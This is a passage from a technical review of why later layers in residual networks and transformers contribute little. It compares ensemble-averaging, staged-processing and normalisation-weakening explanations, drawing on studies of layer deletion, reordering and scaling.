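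Averaging over all paths equally has not been very informative either. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) defines effective depth as the average path length. A residual block with two layers of weights has one path of length 2 and one of length 0, so its effective depth is 1. Across eight image networks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with effective depth and 0.94 with the number of layers, so the two measures were indistinguishable as predictors of accuracy in this sample.

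### Successive estimates of the same features

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) ask how later blocks still work when deleting an earlier one changes all their inputs, which the path picture leaves unexplained. They propose that blocks with the same dimensions all estimate the same features. The first block in such a group produces a rough estimate, and the rest refine it. Deleting a block therefore gives later blocks a slightly worse estimate, but still of the kind they learned to handle. Shuffling blocks does limited harm for the same reason.

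They turn this into a testable condition. If a(k) is the value of a feature after block k, and A is the value towards which it is converging, then

average of (a(k) − A) = 0.

Each block's estimate of the final values may be wrong for a given image but should be right on average, so the block's update should average zero over many images. In a 50-layer residual network, measured on 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four groups of blocks, and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. The last group, which has three blocks, underestimated the final values.

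A block can have an average update of zero without refining an existing estimate. For example, it could add 1 to some feature for half of all inputs and subtract 1 for the other half, which may write something entirely new. The narrowing spread is better evidence of refinement, because it shows the estimates closing in on a value.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explain why training might produce such refinement. For a small update u to a state h,

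loss(h + u) ≈ loss(h) + u · g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The dot product u · g is negative when the update points against the gradient, so training to reduce the loss encourages each block to take a small step downhill. In four residual networks, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block, and more strongly so at the later ones. The approximation also works best there, because the later updates were small.

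Early blocks behaved differently in two of the networks, which had only one ordinary layer outside the residual blocks. The first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and deleting them ruined the network's performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build new representations and later blocks refine them. They also examined borderline images, for which a shift of less than 10% in probability would change whether the answer was right. In the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, each block corrected a sizeable share of the borderline images that were still misclassified after the previous block, although overall accuracy barely changed.

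Belrose and colleagues repeated both tests on Pythia 6.9B, a transformer with 32 layers. Deleting the first layer ruined its predictions, but deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine between the update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size. That is far more than chance would produce between vectors with over 8 million entries, but it means that at most 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The updates reduce the loss, as this view predicts, but most of each update could serve other purposes, such as preparing information for later layers.

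### Why averaging gives a loss term proportional to 1/L

If layers make overlapping corrections, adding more of them should help in the way that taking more measurements helps. The argument comes from Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. Suppose that L layers share a task, and that each tries to approximate the whole correction but contributes only 1/L of it to the sum. Layer l makes an error e(l), so the error in the final state is

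E = (e(1) + e(2) + … + e(L)) / L.

Suppose also that each error averages zero, has an average squared size of σ², and is independent of the others. Squaring the sum produces L terms of the form e(l)², which average σ² each, and many products of two different errors, which average zero. The average squared error is therefore

average of E² = L × σ² / L² = σ² / L.

The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error raises it in proportion to the square of the error. An error proportional to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, therefore adds loss proportional to 1/L.

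If the part of the loss that is inversely proportional to depth is 0.10 in a 24-layer model, it falls to 0.05 with 48 layers and 0.025 with 96. The first doubling adds 24 layers and lowers the loss by 0.05, while the second adds 48 layers and lowers it by only 0.025. The rest of the loss, including the part due to the unpredictability of text, does not change. Averaging is therefore an inefficient way to use depth, but it also means that removing any one layer does little harm.

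Depth could instead work like a numerical simulation of smooth motion, in which more layers mean smaller and more accurate steps. In a network with L layers, each step has an error of order 1/L². If those errors are independent, their total is of order 1/L^1.5, and squaring it gives a loss term proportional to 1/L³. Doubling the depth would cut that term to an eighth. The two mechanisms can look alike from layer to layer but still lead to different losses.

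### Inverse depth scaling in language models

Liu and colleagues first measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in three families of language models: Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers each turned it by nearly 90 degrees. The layers in between turned it by small, similar angles for 99.6% of tokens. For the remaining 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the residual stream stopped changing early. In OPT the last layer did not stand out in this way, and the final few layers seemed to act together.

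In Pythia models of different depths, the average angle per middle layer shrank roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Deeper models therefore spread a similar total change over more layers. If they had used the same early layers as shallower models and then added more abstract steps, a layer near the start should have made an update of about the same size in both. The updates of neighbouring layers also pointed in quite different directions, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path.

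They then fitted a formula for the loss to results from the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained at many sizes:

loss = a / width^α + b / depth^β + c / data^γ + constant.

Fitting the 203 data points gave a depth exponent β of 1.2 ± 0.3, and the fitted losses differed from the real ones by 0.4% on average. Subtracting 2 from the depth, to count only the middle layers, changed the exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2. Averaging predicts an exponent of 1, which is within both ranges, and 3 is far outside them. With an exponent between 0.9 and 1.5, doubling the depth would cut the depth term by 46% to 65%.

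The fit is good, but the exponent is less certain than it might seem. The formula has seven free parameters and was chosen because it was plausible, not derived from first principles. The fit excludes the 40 points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training. The wider Chinchilla models were also deeper, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate. Refitting on resampled data gave an exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, which is oddly small compared with the main estimate's uncertainty of 0.3.

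Toy experiments allowed a comparison with cases where the correct mechanism was known. Small residual "student" networks of 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a 128-layer "teacher". When every teacher layer had the same weights, the teacher's states changed smoothly, and the students' depth exponent rose to about 3 when training converged, as the smooth-motion theory predicts. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the students' updates were small, even and weakly related, much like those in the language models.

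In a further variation, each student block was designed to simulate smooth motion more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it near 1 with the irregular one, so the two mechanisms respond differently to the same design change. However, the toy networks had no attention, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism could produce the same exponent and similar states in a language model.

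They also found a limit to the idea that all middle layers do the same job. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" made the model fail. They then restored one correct state at a time, for one token at one depth, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

The layers fell into two groups. In the earlier group, restoring the state of any token in "The Space Needle" helped. In the later group, the state of "downtown" mattered instead. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group retrieves facts about the building and the second extracts the city, with averaging inside each group. A deeper network would then have more layers in each group but no more groups. This makes the view similar to the idea that layers form successive stages with different functions.

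The evidence for averaging inside the groups is weak. Information in the residual stream persists, so restoring it can work at many depths even if a single layer wrote it. The researchers instead interpret the fluctuations in recovery from layer to layer as a sign of noisy, repeated computation. They used one prompt and one sample of noise, and only one of the six Pythia models they tried gave "Seattle" a meaningful probability in the first place.

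### An exact expansion

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, make the path picture mathematically precise for nonlinear blocks. They multiply every block's update by a number λ and expand the result in powers of λ. For blocks with functions F₁ to Fₙ and an input z, the final state is

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + higher-order terms,

where the second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. Fⱼ′ is the derivative of block j, so each of these terms gives the change in block j's output, to a first approximation, when block i alters its input.

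The first-order sum is an ordinary ensemble, in which every block works on the original input and the results add up. With 54 blocks it has 54 terms, while the second-order sum has 1,431. Deleting a block removes its own term and every pair that includes it. This does little harm if the pair terms are small, because the blocks then act almost independently. Large pair terms mean that later blocks depend on the outputs of earlier ones, which the skip tests of Csordás and colleagues examine in language models.

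The expansion also shows why adding blocks can make a network unstable. The number of terms grows as 2^n, and without normalisation the output can grow with it. Dherin and Munn found that an image network without normalisation trained at 10 blocks but not at 100. Setting λ to 1/n, which turns the first sum into an average, made training possible at 1,000 blocks, with an accuracy of 81.5%. Setting λ to 1/√n, which leaves more of the higher-order terms, gave 86.8%. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress those terms too much. If so, the interactions between blocks are useful, and an average of independent blocks is an incomplete description of the network.

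### Paths that share weights

The paths of a residual network are combinations of the same few blocks, unlike the members of a real ensemble, which are separate models. The network of Veit and colleagues has 2^54 paths but only 54 functions. Each function lies on half of the paths, so a fault in one affects all of those paths at once. The blocks also train together, so no path has to give a good answer on its own. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles and claim only that they behave like ensembles.

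The 1/L argument avoids part of this objection, because it needs independent errors from L layers and not from 2^L paths. But the layers read from the same stream, and their errors may well be correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average squared error becomes

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / L).

If the layers' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, going from 24 layers to 48 reduces the variance of their average by only 14%, compared with 50% for independent errors. Averaging can't remove the term σ²ρ, which is the same at every depth, so it would be included in the constant in the formula fitted to the Chinchilla models. Layers could therefore share a good deal of their error and still produce an exponent near 1.

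Training may also change which paths matter. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derive how much paths of each length contribute to the loss. In a very deep network, most of the contribution comes from paths whose length is close to a fraction s / (1 + s) of the full depth, where s grows with the scale of the weights. In a 100-layer network, these paths would be about 33 layers long when s is 0.5 and about 67 when s is 2. With common starting weights the fraction is below one half, but they predict that the scale of the weights grows during training, which shifts the implicit ensemble towards longer paths.

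Their mathematics relies on the assumptions, among others, that the weights are spread evenly through the network and that its units switch on independently, and they state that such assumptions do not hold in real networks. Their experiments were small. In a 10-layer network, the scaling factors applied after normalisation increased during training, and in a network without normalisation the weights themselves grew. Both changes should lengthen the dominant paths, but the experiments did not measure path lengths directly. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along individual paths in a network after it had finished training, and it still came mostly from short ones.

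## The view that layers do different jobs in successive stages

On the view that layers work in stages, a network's layers fall into a few successive groups, each with its own job. The network can lose one layer of a group because neighbouring layers do similar work, but no group can do another's job. If the middle layers all made the same kind of correction, by contrast, they would be interchangeable.

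### From edges to objects, and from grammar to meaning

In image networks, early layers respond to edges and curves, and later layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects. Researchers including Tenney and colleagues (2019) found a comparable order in BERT, an early transformer that learns by filling in missing words. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) summarises this work as showing that BERT's states capture surface features of the text first, then syntax, then meaning.

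In models that generate text, researchers have trained probes for sentiment, for the truth of a statement and for when events happened. Lad, Lee and colleagues note in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) that the accuracy of such probes typically rises through the early layers, peaks near the midpoint and then declines. Because probes alone cannot show what a network uses, Lad and colleagues combined them with experiments that alter the network, and they propose four stages.

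### Deleting and swapping neighbouring layers

*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tests four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32, by deleting a layer or swapping it with the next one at each depth, without retraining. The paper reports that the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and the version that appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 gives the same range. That range can't hold for every layer, though, because deleting or swapping the first one wrecked the predictions of all eight models, which then spread their probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models but little in GPT-2.

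Between these extremes, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers' operations work in either order, though they say this interpretation needs more testing.

Overlapping corrections would explain the robustness of middle layers as well as stages would, so the case for stages depends on measurements of what the layers in each range of depth do. Lad and colleagues made these measurements on up to 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

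### One prompt through four stages

Take an invented prompt, "During the refurbishments, the bank stayed", which might continue with "open".

The tokeniser may split "refurbishments" into pieces such as "ref", "urb" and "ishments", none of which means building work. Early layers combine information from such pieces at the last one, whose vector can then represent the whole word. Lad and colleagues call this stage detokenisation. They found an attention head (one of several units that run in parallel in an attention sublayer) that does this in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. At the last token of a long word, the head attends most to the word's first token, a pattern missing from their comparison set of unrelated tokens. Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth.

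Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which moves each token into the form the rest of the network needs. Deleting this layer would therefore do great damage even if no layer combined tokens into words, so the damage is weaker evidence for detokenisation than it seems.

During feature engineering, which lasts until roughly the middle of the network, layers add information about meaning. For example, the vector for "bank" might come to indicate that the word means a business rather than the side of a river. To test this, Lad and colleagues gave five models pairs of sentences containing the same word and trained probes to classify whether it had the same meaning in both. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but it ranged only from about 53% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

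At this depth the logit lens still gives no clear prediction. Lad and colleagues measure the uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and 10 bits when the probability is spread evenly over 1,024 tokens. Entropy stays high through the first half of the network. They infer that the features are present but that the network has not yet turned them into a prediction. Part of the effect may come from the lens, which Belrose and colleagues found unreliable in early layers.

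From about the midpoint, the entropy and the KL divergence from the final prediction fall steadily. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling. At the prompt's last token, "stayed", the model now uses information about the bank and the building work to raise the scores of words such as "open", "closed" and "shut".

The proposed mechanism involves the individual units of the MLP, called neurons, each of which adds a multiple of a fixed vector w to the stream. Multiplying w by the output matrix W shows how the neuron shifts the logit of every token. Most neurons shift many logits slightly. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and has little effect on nearly all others, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few. Across the 16 models, prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint and become more common after it. Lad and colleagues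 suggest that many of them raise the logit of the same token, which would explain why this part of the network tolerates deletions. A single stage may therefore consist of overlapping corrections, as in the account of Liu and colleagues.

Near the end of the network, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons become much more common. In the example, the suppression neurons might lower the score of "closed" and leave "open" clearly ahead. Lad and colleagues call this residual sharpening. They also found that the norm of MLP outputs grows with depth and is largest in the final layers. In a Pre-LN model the residual stream grows too, so a larger output need not have a larger effect. However, Csordás and colleagues found that outputs also grow relative to the stream in the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

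Another experiment ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, so that layers 5, 6 and 7, for example, became 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. Repeating layers in the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its output, and repeating those 80–90% of the way through also improved benchmark scores. But repeating a layer full of prediction neurons should also lower entropy, so the result does not distinguish between the last two stages.

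The conference version calls the last stage "residual calibration". The change of name matters because a model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, and achieving that can mean lowering confidence as well as raising it. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) report a late "confidence correction phase" in several open models answering MMLU questions, in which confidence changes after the model has settled on an answer. This supports the view that late layers do a distinct job, but a broader one than sharpening.

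### Reordering and repeating the middle layers

Swapping adjacent layers moves each one by only one place. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged long runs of middle layers, mainly in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, who add different things to one canvas. They kept Llama2-7B's weights fixed, but BERT's standard evaluation includes some further training, which gave it a chance to adapt to the rearrangement. The Llama results are therefore the cleaner test.

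For each run of middle layers, they tried six alternatives:

- skip all the layers;
- replace each with a copy of the network's central layer;
- run them in reverse order;
- run them in random order;
- run them side by side on the same input and average their outputs;
- do the same, but feed the average back in and repeat, three times in all.

They scored Llama2-7B on five benchmarks, from commonsense questions to mathematics, with 0 for guessing and 1 for the intact model, and compared the medians. Copying the central layer did by far the most harm, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. The other changes, from most to least harmful, were skipping the layers, running them side by side, reversing them, running them in random order, and using the looped version.

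To illustrate what this ranking implies, suppose that three middle layers start from (0, 0, 0) and add (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whatever their input. The network needs the sum, (1, 1, 1).

| Treatment of the three layers | Result | Distance from (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Run in any order | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Run side by side and averaged, three times | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Run side by side and averaged, once | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.15 |
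| Skipped | (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 |
| Replaced by three copies of the middle layer | (0, 3, 0) | 2.45 |

Apart from the tie at the top, the order matches the measured one. These three layers share a format, in that each can work with whatever state it receives and later layers can use what it adds, but they have different functions. If they had the same function, and each added (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), three copies of one layer would give exactly the right result.

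The same reasoning applies to Llama2-7B. Running its middle layers in the wrong order works better than skipping them, so they must add something useful even to states from unfamiliar depths. Replacing them with copies of the central layer works worse than skipping them, so that layer can't supply what the others add. Sun and colleagues conclude that middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions.

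This is a problem for the simplest version of the averaging argument. If every layer attempted the same whole correction c with its own error e, replacing them all with copies of one layer would leave an error of size e, while skipping them all would leave an error of size c. Copying could then do more harm than skipping only if e were larger than c. Errors that large are conceivable, because Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring updates point in quite different directions, but they would mean that most of what a layer writes is specific to that layer.

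The copying test is limited because Sun and colleagues copied only the central layer, so replacing more layers meant replacing some that were further from it. Garcia found pairs of middle layers in GPT-2 Medium that were closer together and could replace each other with little effect. Function may therefore change gradually with depth, so that only neighbouring layers do almost the same job.

The ranking also does not show that the layers must work in sequence, since the layers in the example do not use their input. Two other results are better evidence of sequence. The model performs better with its layers in random order than in reverse order, perhaps because a random order keeps about half of all pairs of layers in their original order and a reversal keeps none. And when the layers ran side by side, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of mathematics word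 problems, where it fell steeply. Sun and colleagues infer that order matters more for reasoning than for tasks such as commonsense questions, which is one way that a layer's importance varies with the task.

They also looked for evidence of successive stages in the looped version. A layer may need what another layer adds before it can do its own job, and a second pass gives every layer access to what the others added in the first. Consistent with this, the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers involved. But the example in the table shows the same growth without any dependence between layers. Averaging the outputs of 12 layers shrinks each update to a twelfth of its size, and 12 passes restore it. The finding therefore does not settle whether the layers build on each other.

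### States in the middle of the network

If the final layers turn general features into one specific prediction, middle-layer states should be more useful for other tasks than final-layer states. Shao and colleagues cite evidence for this from Skean and colleagues (2025), who found that mid-depth states worked better than final ones on other tasks. They also cite Wendler and colleagues (2024), who applied the logit lens to a model writing in a language other than English and found that its intermediate predictions at first resembled English and switched to the target language only in the last few layers.

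Shao and colleagues tested the same idea by comparing questions across languages. Suppose a model receives "What is the capital of France?" in English and in Chinese, along with a different question in English. If the middle layers work on meaning, the model's representations of the two versions should be most alike in those layers, and its representations of the two English questions should be least alike there.

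Shao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on four sets of logic and mathematics problems in five languages. At every layer they compared the states at the last token of each question, averaging over 1,000 random choices of questions. The similarity between versions of the same question rose to a plateau in the middle layers and dropped near the end. The similarity between different questions in one language fell and then rose again. The pattern was much the same for both models and all the languages, except in the earliest layers, where they suspect the variation comes from differences in how the text splits into tokens.

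They infer three stages: conceptualisation, which turns words into concepts; reasoning; and textualisation, which turns concepts back into words. The crossing curves are good evidence that the middle states depend less on language than the states at either end. The curves are weaker evidence of reasoning, since a layer that merely stored the meaning of a question would produce the same plateau.

Shao and colleagues also divide the reasoning stage into active and idle layers. They call a layer idle if its state has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its neighbour's, as in layers 23 to 28 in one of their tests. But similar states alone don't show that a layer is idle. Shao and colleagues expect harder tasks to leave fewer layers idle, so the boundary between active and idle layers would depend on the task as well as the model.

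### How distinct the stages are

Researchers disagree on the number of stages. Lad and colleagues count four, while Sun and colleagues divide the layers into three groups (beginning, middle and ending). The middle group covers most of the layers that Lad and colleagues split between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. Both accounts can be right if layers with different functions represent information in the same format, but they show that the number of stages depends on what researchers measure.

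The broad pattern recurs across models. Sun and colleagues found their three groups in Llama2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with more beginning and middle layers in the larger ones. The details differ more. Prediction and suppression neurons make up at most about 3% of a layer's neurons in the GPT-2 models, but about 10% in Pythia and 25% in Phi, a family of small models from Microsoft. Lad and colleagues studied models that are small by current standards. They ran their main deletion and swapping tests on only two of the five families, though they also deleted layers from the Phi models.

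Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. They say that several stages may occur within one layer and that tokens may follow different paths. Averaging across tokens can then hide sharp changes. If one token's prediction forms at layer 10 and another's at layer 20, the average curve slopes gently between those layers.

Smooth change could also produce many of the same plots. A probe's accuracy will rise and fall if layers gradually add information about meaning and gradually overwrite it, with no boundary anywhere. Entropy can fall steadily for similar reasons. Lad and colleagues used CKA to find blocks of similar layers, which they interpret as stages, but smooth change can also make nearby layers look alike and distant ones look different. For example, if the stream turns by 90 degrees over 12 layers, at a constant 7.5 degrees per layer, neighbouring states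 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and states six layers apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

If there is a sharp boundary in the states, one pair of neighbouring layers should differ much more than the pairs on either side. The angles that Liu and colleagues measured in Pythia-410M show this pattern only at the first and last layers. That fits a division into beginning, middle and end, but gives no sign of a boundary near the midpoint. There could still be one, since layers can begin to change the states in a different direction while the angle between neighbouring layers stays the same.

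The best evidence for a change at the midpoint comes from another test by Lad and colleagues, on Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They swapped two neighbouring layers, then compared each moved MLP's output with its output in its old position and with the output of the MLP it had replaced. In the feature-engineering range, a moved MLP's output was closer to that of the MLP it had replaced than to its own earlier output. From about halfway, a moved MLP's output stayed much the same as before and was nearly at right angles to that of the MLP it had replaced. The output thus depended more on position in the first half of the network and more on the layer's own weights in the second.

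The attention sublayers showed no common pattern. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, a moved attention sublayer produced much the same output as the one it replaced, whereas in Pythia 1.4B the two outputs were nearly orthogonal. A direct test of the midpoint boundary would swap pairs of layers that are equally far apart, with some pairs on the same side of the boundary and others on opposite sides. If the boundary is real, swaps across it should do clearly more harm than swaps on one side.

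## The view that later layers are weakened by the design of residual networks

Later layers may do little because the network's design limits their influence, rather than because little work is left for them. On this view, a Pre-LN network adds every update to a stream that keeps growing, so each layer changes the stream proportionally less than the one before it. If this is right, changing the design should make later layers and extra depth more useful.

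### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) use "curse of depth" for the finding that later layers contribute something, but much less than earlier ones. They deleted one layer at a time from three Pre-LN models (DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B) and tested each altered model on MMLU. Beyond about the 18th layer, most deletions barely changed the score. In BERT-Large, which uses Post-LN, the later layers mattered more than the early ones.

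BERT also differs from the other models in its size, its training task and the test used to evaluate it. Sun, Song and colleagues therefore trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation. In the Pre-LN model, late layers had similar states, and most layers after the first were removable. In the Post-LN model, the early layers had similar states and were removable. This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects which layers are weak, but it also means that Post-LN has weak layers too.

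### Why the stream outgrows its updates

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, derive how the length of the residual stream grows with depth. If every layer adds an update of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others, the dot products of different updates average zero, as with the independent errors in the averaging argument. The stream's squared length after L layers is therefore L on average, and its length is about √L.

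| Layer | Length of stream | Relative update | Angle the update turns the stream | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 27° | 0.106 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 14° | 0.030 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 7° | 0.008 |

The updates stay the same size because Pre-LN gives every sublayer an input of the same scale, however long the residual stream vector has become. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) likewise derives that the stream's variance grows linearly with depth, which means its length grows with the square root of depth. Everett measured the same trend in untrained networks of feed-forward blocks in *Transforming Rank* (2026).

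Training can alter the smooth decline in the table. Franke and colleagues point out that to overwrite the stream, a layer needs an output about as long as the stream, which would be a length of 8 at layer 64. They suspect that late layers enlarge their outputs through the learned scale in the normalisation step, which makes the stream even longer for the layers that follow. The uneven relative updates that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B also suggest that the decline is at best a tendency.

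The argument also applies only to single layers. Layers 33 to 64 together add a vector of length √32, the same length as the combined output of the first 32 layers, and turn the stream by about 45 degrees. Late layers can therefore be important as a group even when each one is weak.

### What the theorem proves

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each coordinate of its output changes when each coordinate of its input changes slightly. For a Pre-LN sublayer it has the form

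Jacobian = I + (derivative of the sublayer) × (derivative of the normalisation).

The identity matrix, I, comes from the skip connection. The last factor shrinks as the stream grows, because normalising divides by the stream's length. If the stream has length 2, shifting it sideways by 0.1 moves its unit-length copy by about 0.05. At length 8, the same shift moves the copy by about 0.0125. The Jacobian of a late layer therefore approaches the identity, a trend that Sun, Song and colleagues observed in LLaMA2-7B.

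A layer with an identity Jacobian passes on changes in its input unaltered, but the layer may still be essential. For example, a layer that adds (0, 1) to every input has an identity Jacobian, and removing it could make the model's answer wrong.

Sun, Song and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how strongly the whole network's output can respond to a change in its input. They assume that the states and weights follow independent normal distributions with a mean of zero, which is unlikely to hold after training. Under these assumptions, the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The limit is the same at any depth if the variance grows exponentially, but rises in proportion to depth if the growth is linear.

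They infer from the exponential case that the deep layers of a very deep network act almost as identity maps. However, a stream can grow exponentially only if its updates grow too, in which case the updates don't shrink relative to the stream. Equal updates in unrelated directions give linear growth, which is the other end of the range. The theorem therefore adds little to the simpler argument that, as the stream grows, each late layer has less influence unless its weights grow to compensate.

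This weakening helps preserve the network's sensitivity to its input. Everett measured the effective rank of the whole network's Jacobian, roughly the number of independent directions in which a change to the input still affects the output. Each feed-forward block loses some of these directions, and its skip connection restores them. Post-LN resets the stream to a fixed length after every block, so late blocks keep their full influence and the lost directions accumulate. In deep Post-LN networks with large starting weights, the effective rank fell to 1–2% of the width, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped towards chance. In Pre-LN networks, it stayed above 20%, and training succeeded at every setting. The networks had no attention, but the result suggests that strengthening late layers may make training less stable.

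### LayerNorm Scaling

The remedy that Sun, Song and colleagues propose, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of each sublayer in layer l by 1/√l. Layer 4 receives half the usual input and layer 64 an eighth. It seems odd to help the late layers by shrinking their inputs the most, but the influence of a layer also depends on the length of the stream, which the scaling keeps down. If outputs shrink in proportion to inputs, the squared length after 64 layers is

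1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.74,

so the stream has a length of about 2.2 instead of 8. An output of length 1 would then be 46% as long as the stream, rather than 12.5%.

However, layer 64's output initially has a length of 1/8, or about 6% of the stream's length, which is a smaller fraction than without the scaling. The late layers can gain only if training enlarges their outputs. Wang and colleagues found that LayerNorm Scaling worked best with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) five times that of Pre-LN, and the higher rate may help the weights grow.

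LayerNorm Scaling outperformed Pre-LN in the pre-training experiments of Sun, Song and colleagues, on models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters. It is less clear that the late layers were responsible. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling brought no improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its depth, and suggests that it concentrates computation in earlier layers. Growing the model, which means starting training with few layers and adding more along the way, raised the depth score in nearly every test. Growing also helped models that already had LayerNorm Scaling, so normalisation alone doesn't determine how much a network uses its late layers.

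LayerNorm Scaling may also stop helping in very deep networks. In the *LayerRoPE* (2026) experiments, models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. The paper promotes a competing design, but it tuned the learning rate for each method.

### Sparsity as a remedy

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* tests how depth affects the usefulness of layers by training Pre-LN models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. A layer is useful here if a linear map cannot adequately replace it.

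| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 13.72 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 | 13 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 | 15 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 | 18 |

Increasing the depth from 12 to 32 layers added only six useful layers. The paper's text says the useful share fell from 0.75 to 0.53, which doesn't quite match these counts, but the share declines either way. The deeper models still predicted text better, perhaps because they also had more parameters. In a separate comparison of models with 1.2 billion parameters, average accuracy on two benchmarks was half a point lower with 32 layers than with 16.

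The proposed remedy is sparsity, defined broadly as anything that reduces how many weights, tokens or separate computations take part. For example, weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training. Training on long texts leads attention to concentrate on a small share of the tokens. In grouped-query attention, several attention heads share the same keys and values, the vectors they use to find and copy information. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs.

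Each of these methods was associated with lower variance in the final layer and, up to a point, with more useful layers. Sharing one set of keys and values among 16 heads halved the variance and raised the number of useful layers from 13 to 14. A mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters had about a third of the variance of an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, and a usefulness score of 0.94 rather than 0.81. However, it had 7 billion parameters in total, so sparsity may not be the only reason for the difference. Combining the methods in a 32-layer model raised its usefulness from 0.53 to 0.75 and its accuracy to more than four points above that of the 16-layer model.

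Lowering variance does not always increase usefulness. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 improved perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83 and usefulness from 0.75 to 0.81. Raising it further to 1.0 reduced the variance again, but usefulness fell to 0.69 and perplexity rose to 15.55. Very long training texts had a similar effect. The mathematical argument for sparsity also relies on a simplified model, presented only as a qualitative guide.

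### Protein language models

If the design of residual networks weakens later layers, it should also do so in transformers that process something other than text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined 26 models, from seven families, trained on protein sequences. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in missing ones, and others learn by diffusion, which involves reconstructing corrupted sequences.

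In most model families, skipping an early or middle layer changed later updates substantially, while skipping a late layer had little effect. This contrast was usually sharper in larger models. It did not sharpen with size in ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts family, which fits the sparsity findings. Weakness in the second half of the layers is therefore not limited to text or next-token prediction. Siji and colleagues studied trained models without varying their normalisation or skip connections, so they could not test the cause of this weakness.

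A growing residual stream alone is hard to reconcile with the results for one model family, ESM3. Its weakest layers were the earliest, and its predictions of the effects of mutations hardly improved over the first 60% of its depth. ESM3 can take both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input, and in those same layers, the states it produced from the sequence closely resembled those it produced from the structure. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. What a model has to learn may therefore affect where its weak layers are.

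### DepthBench

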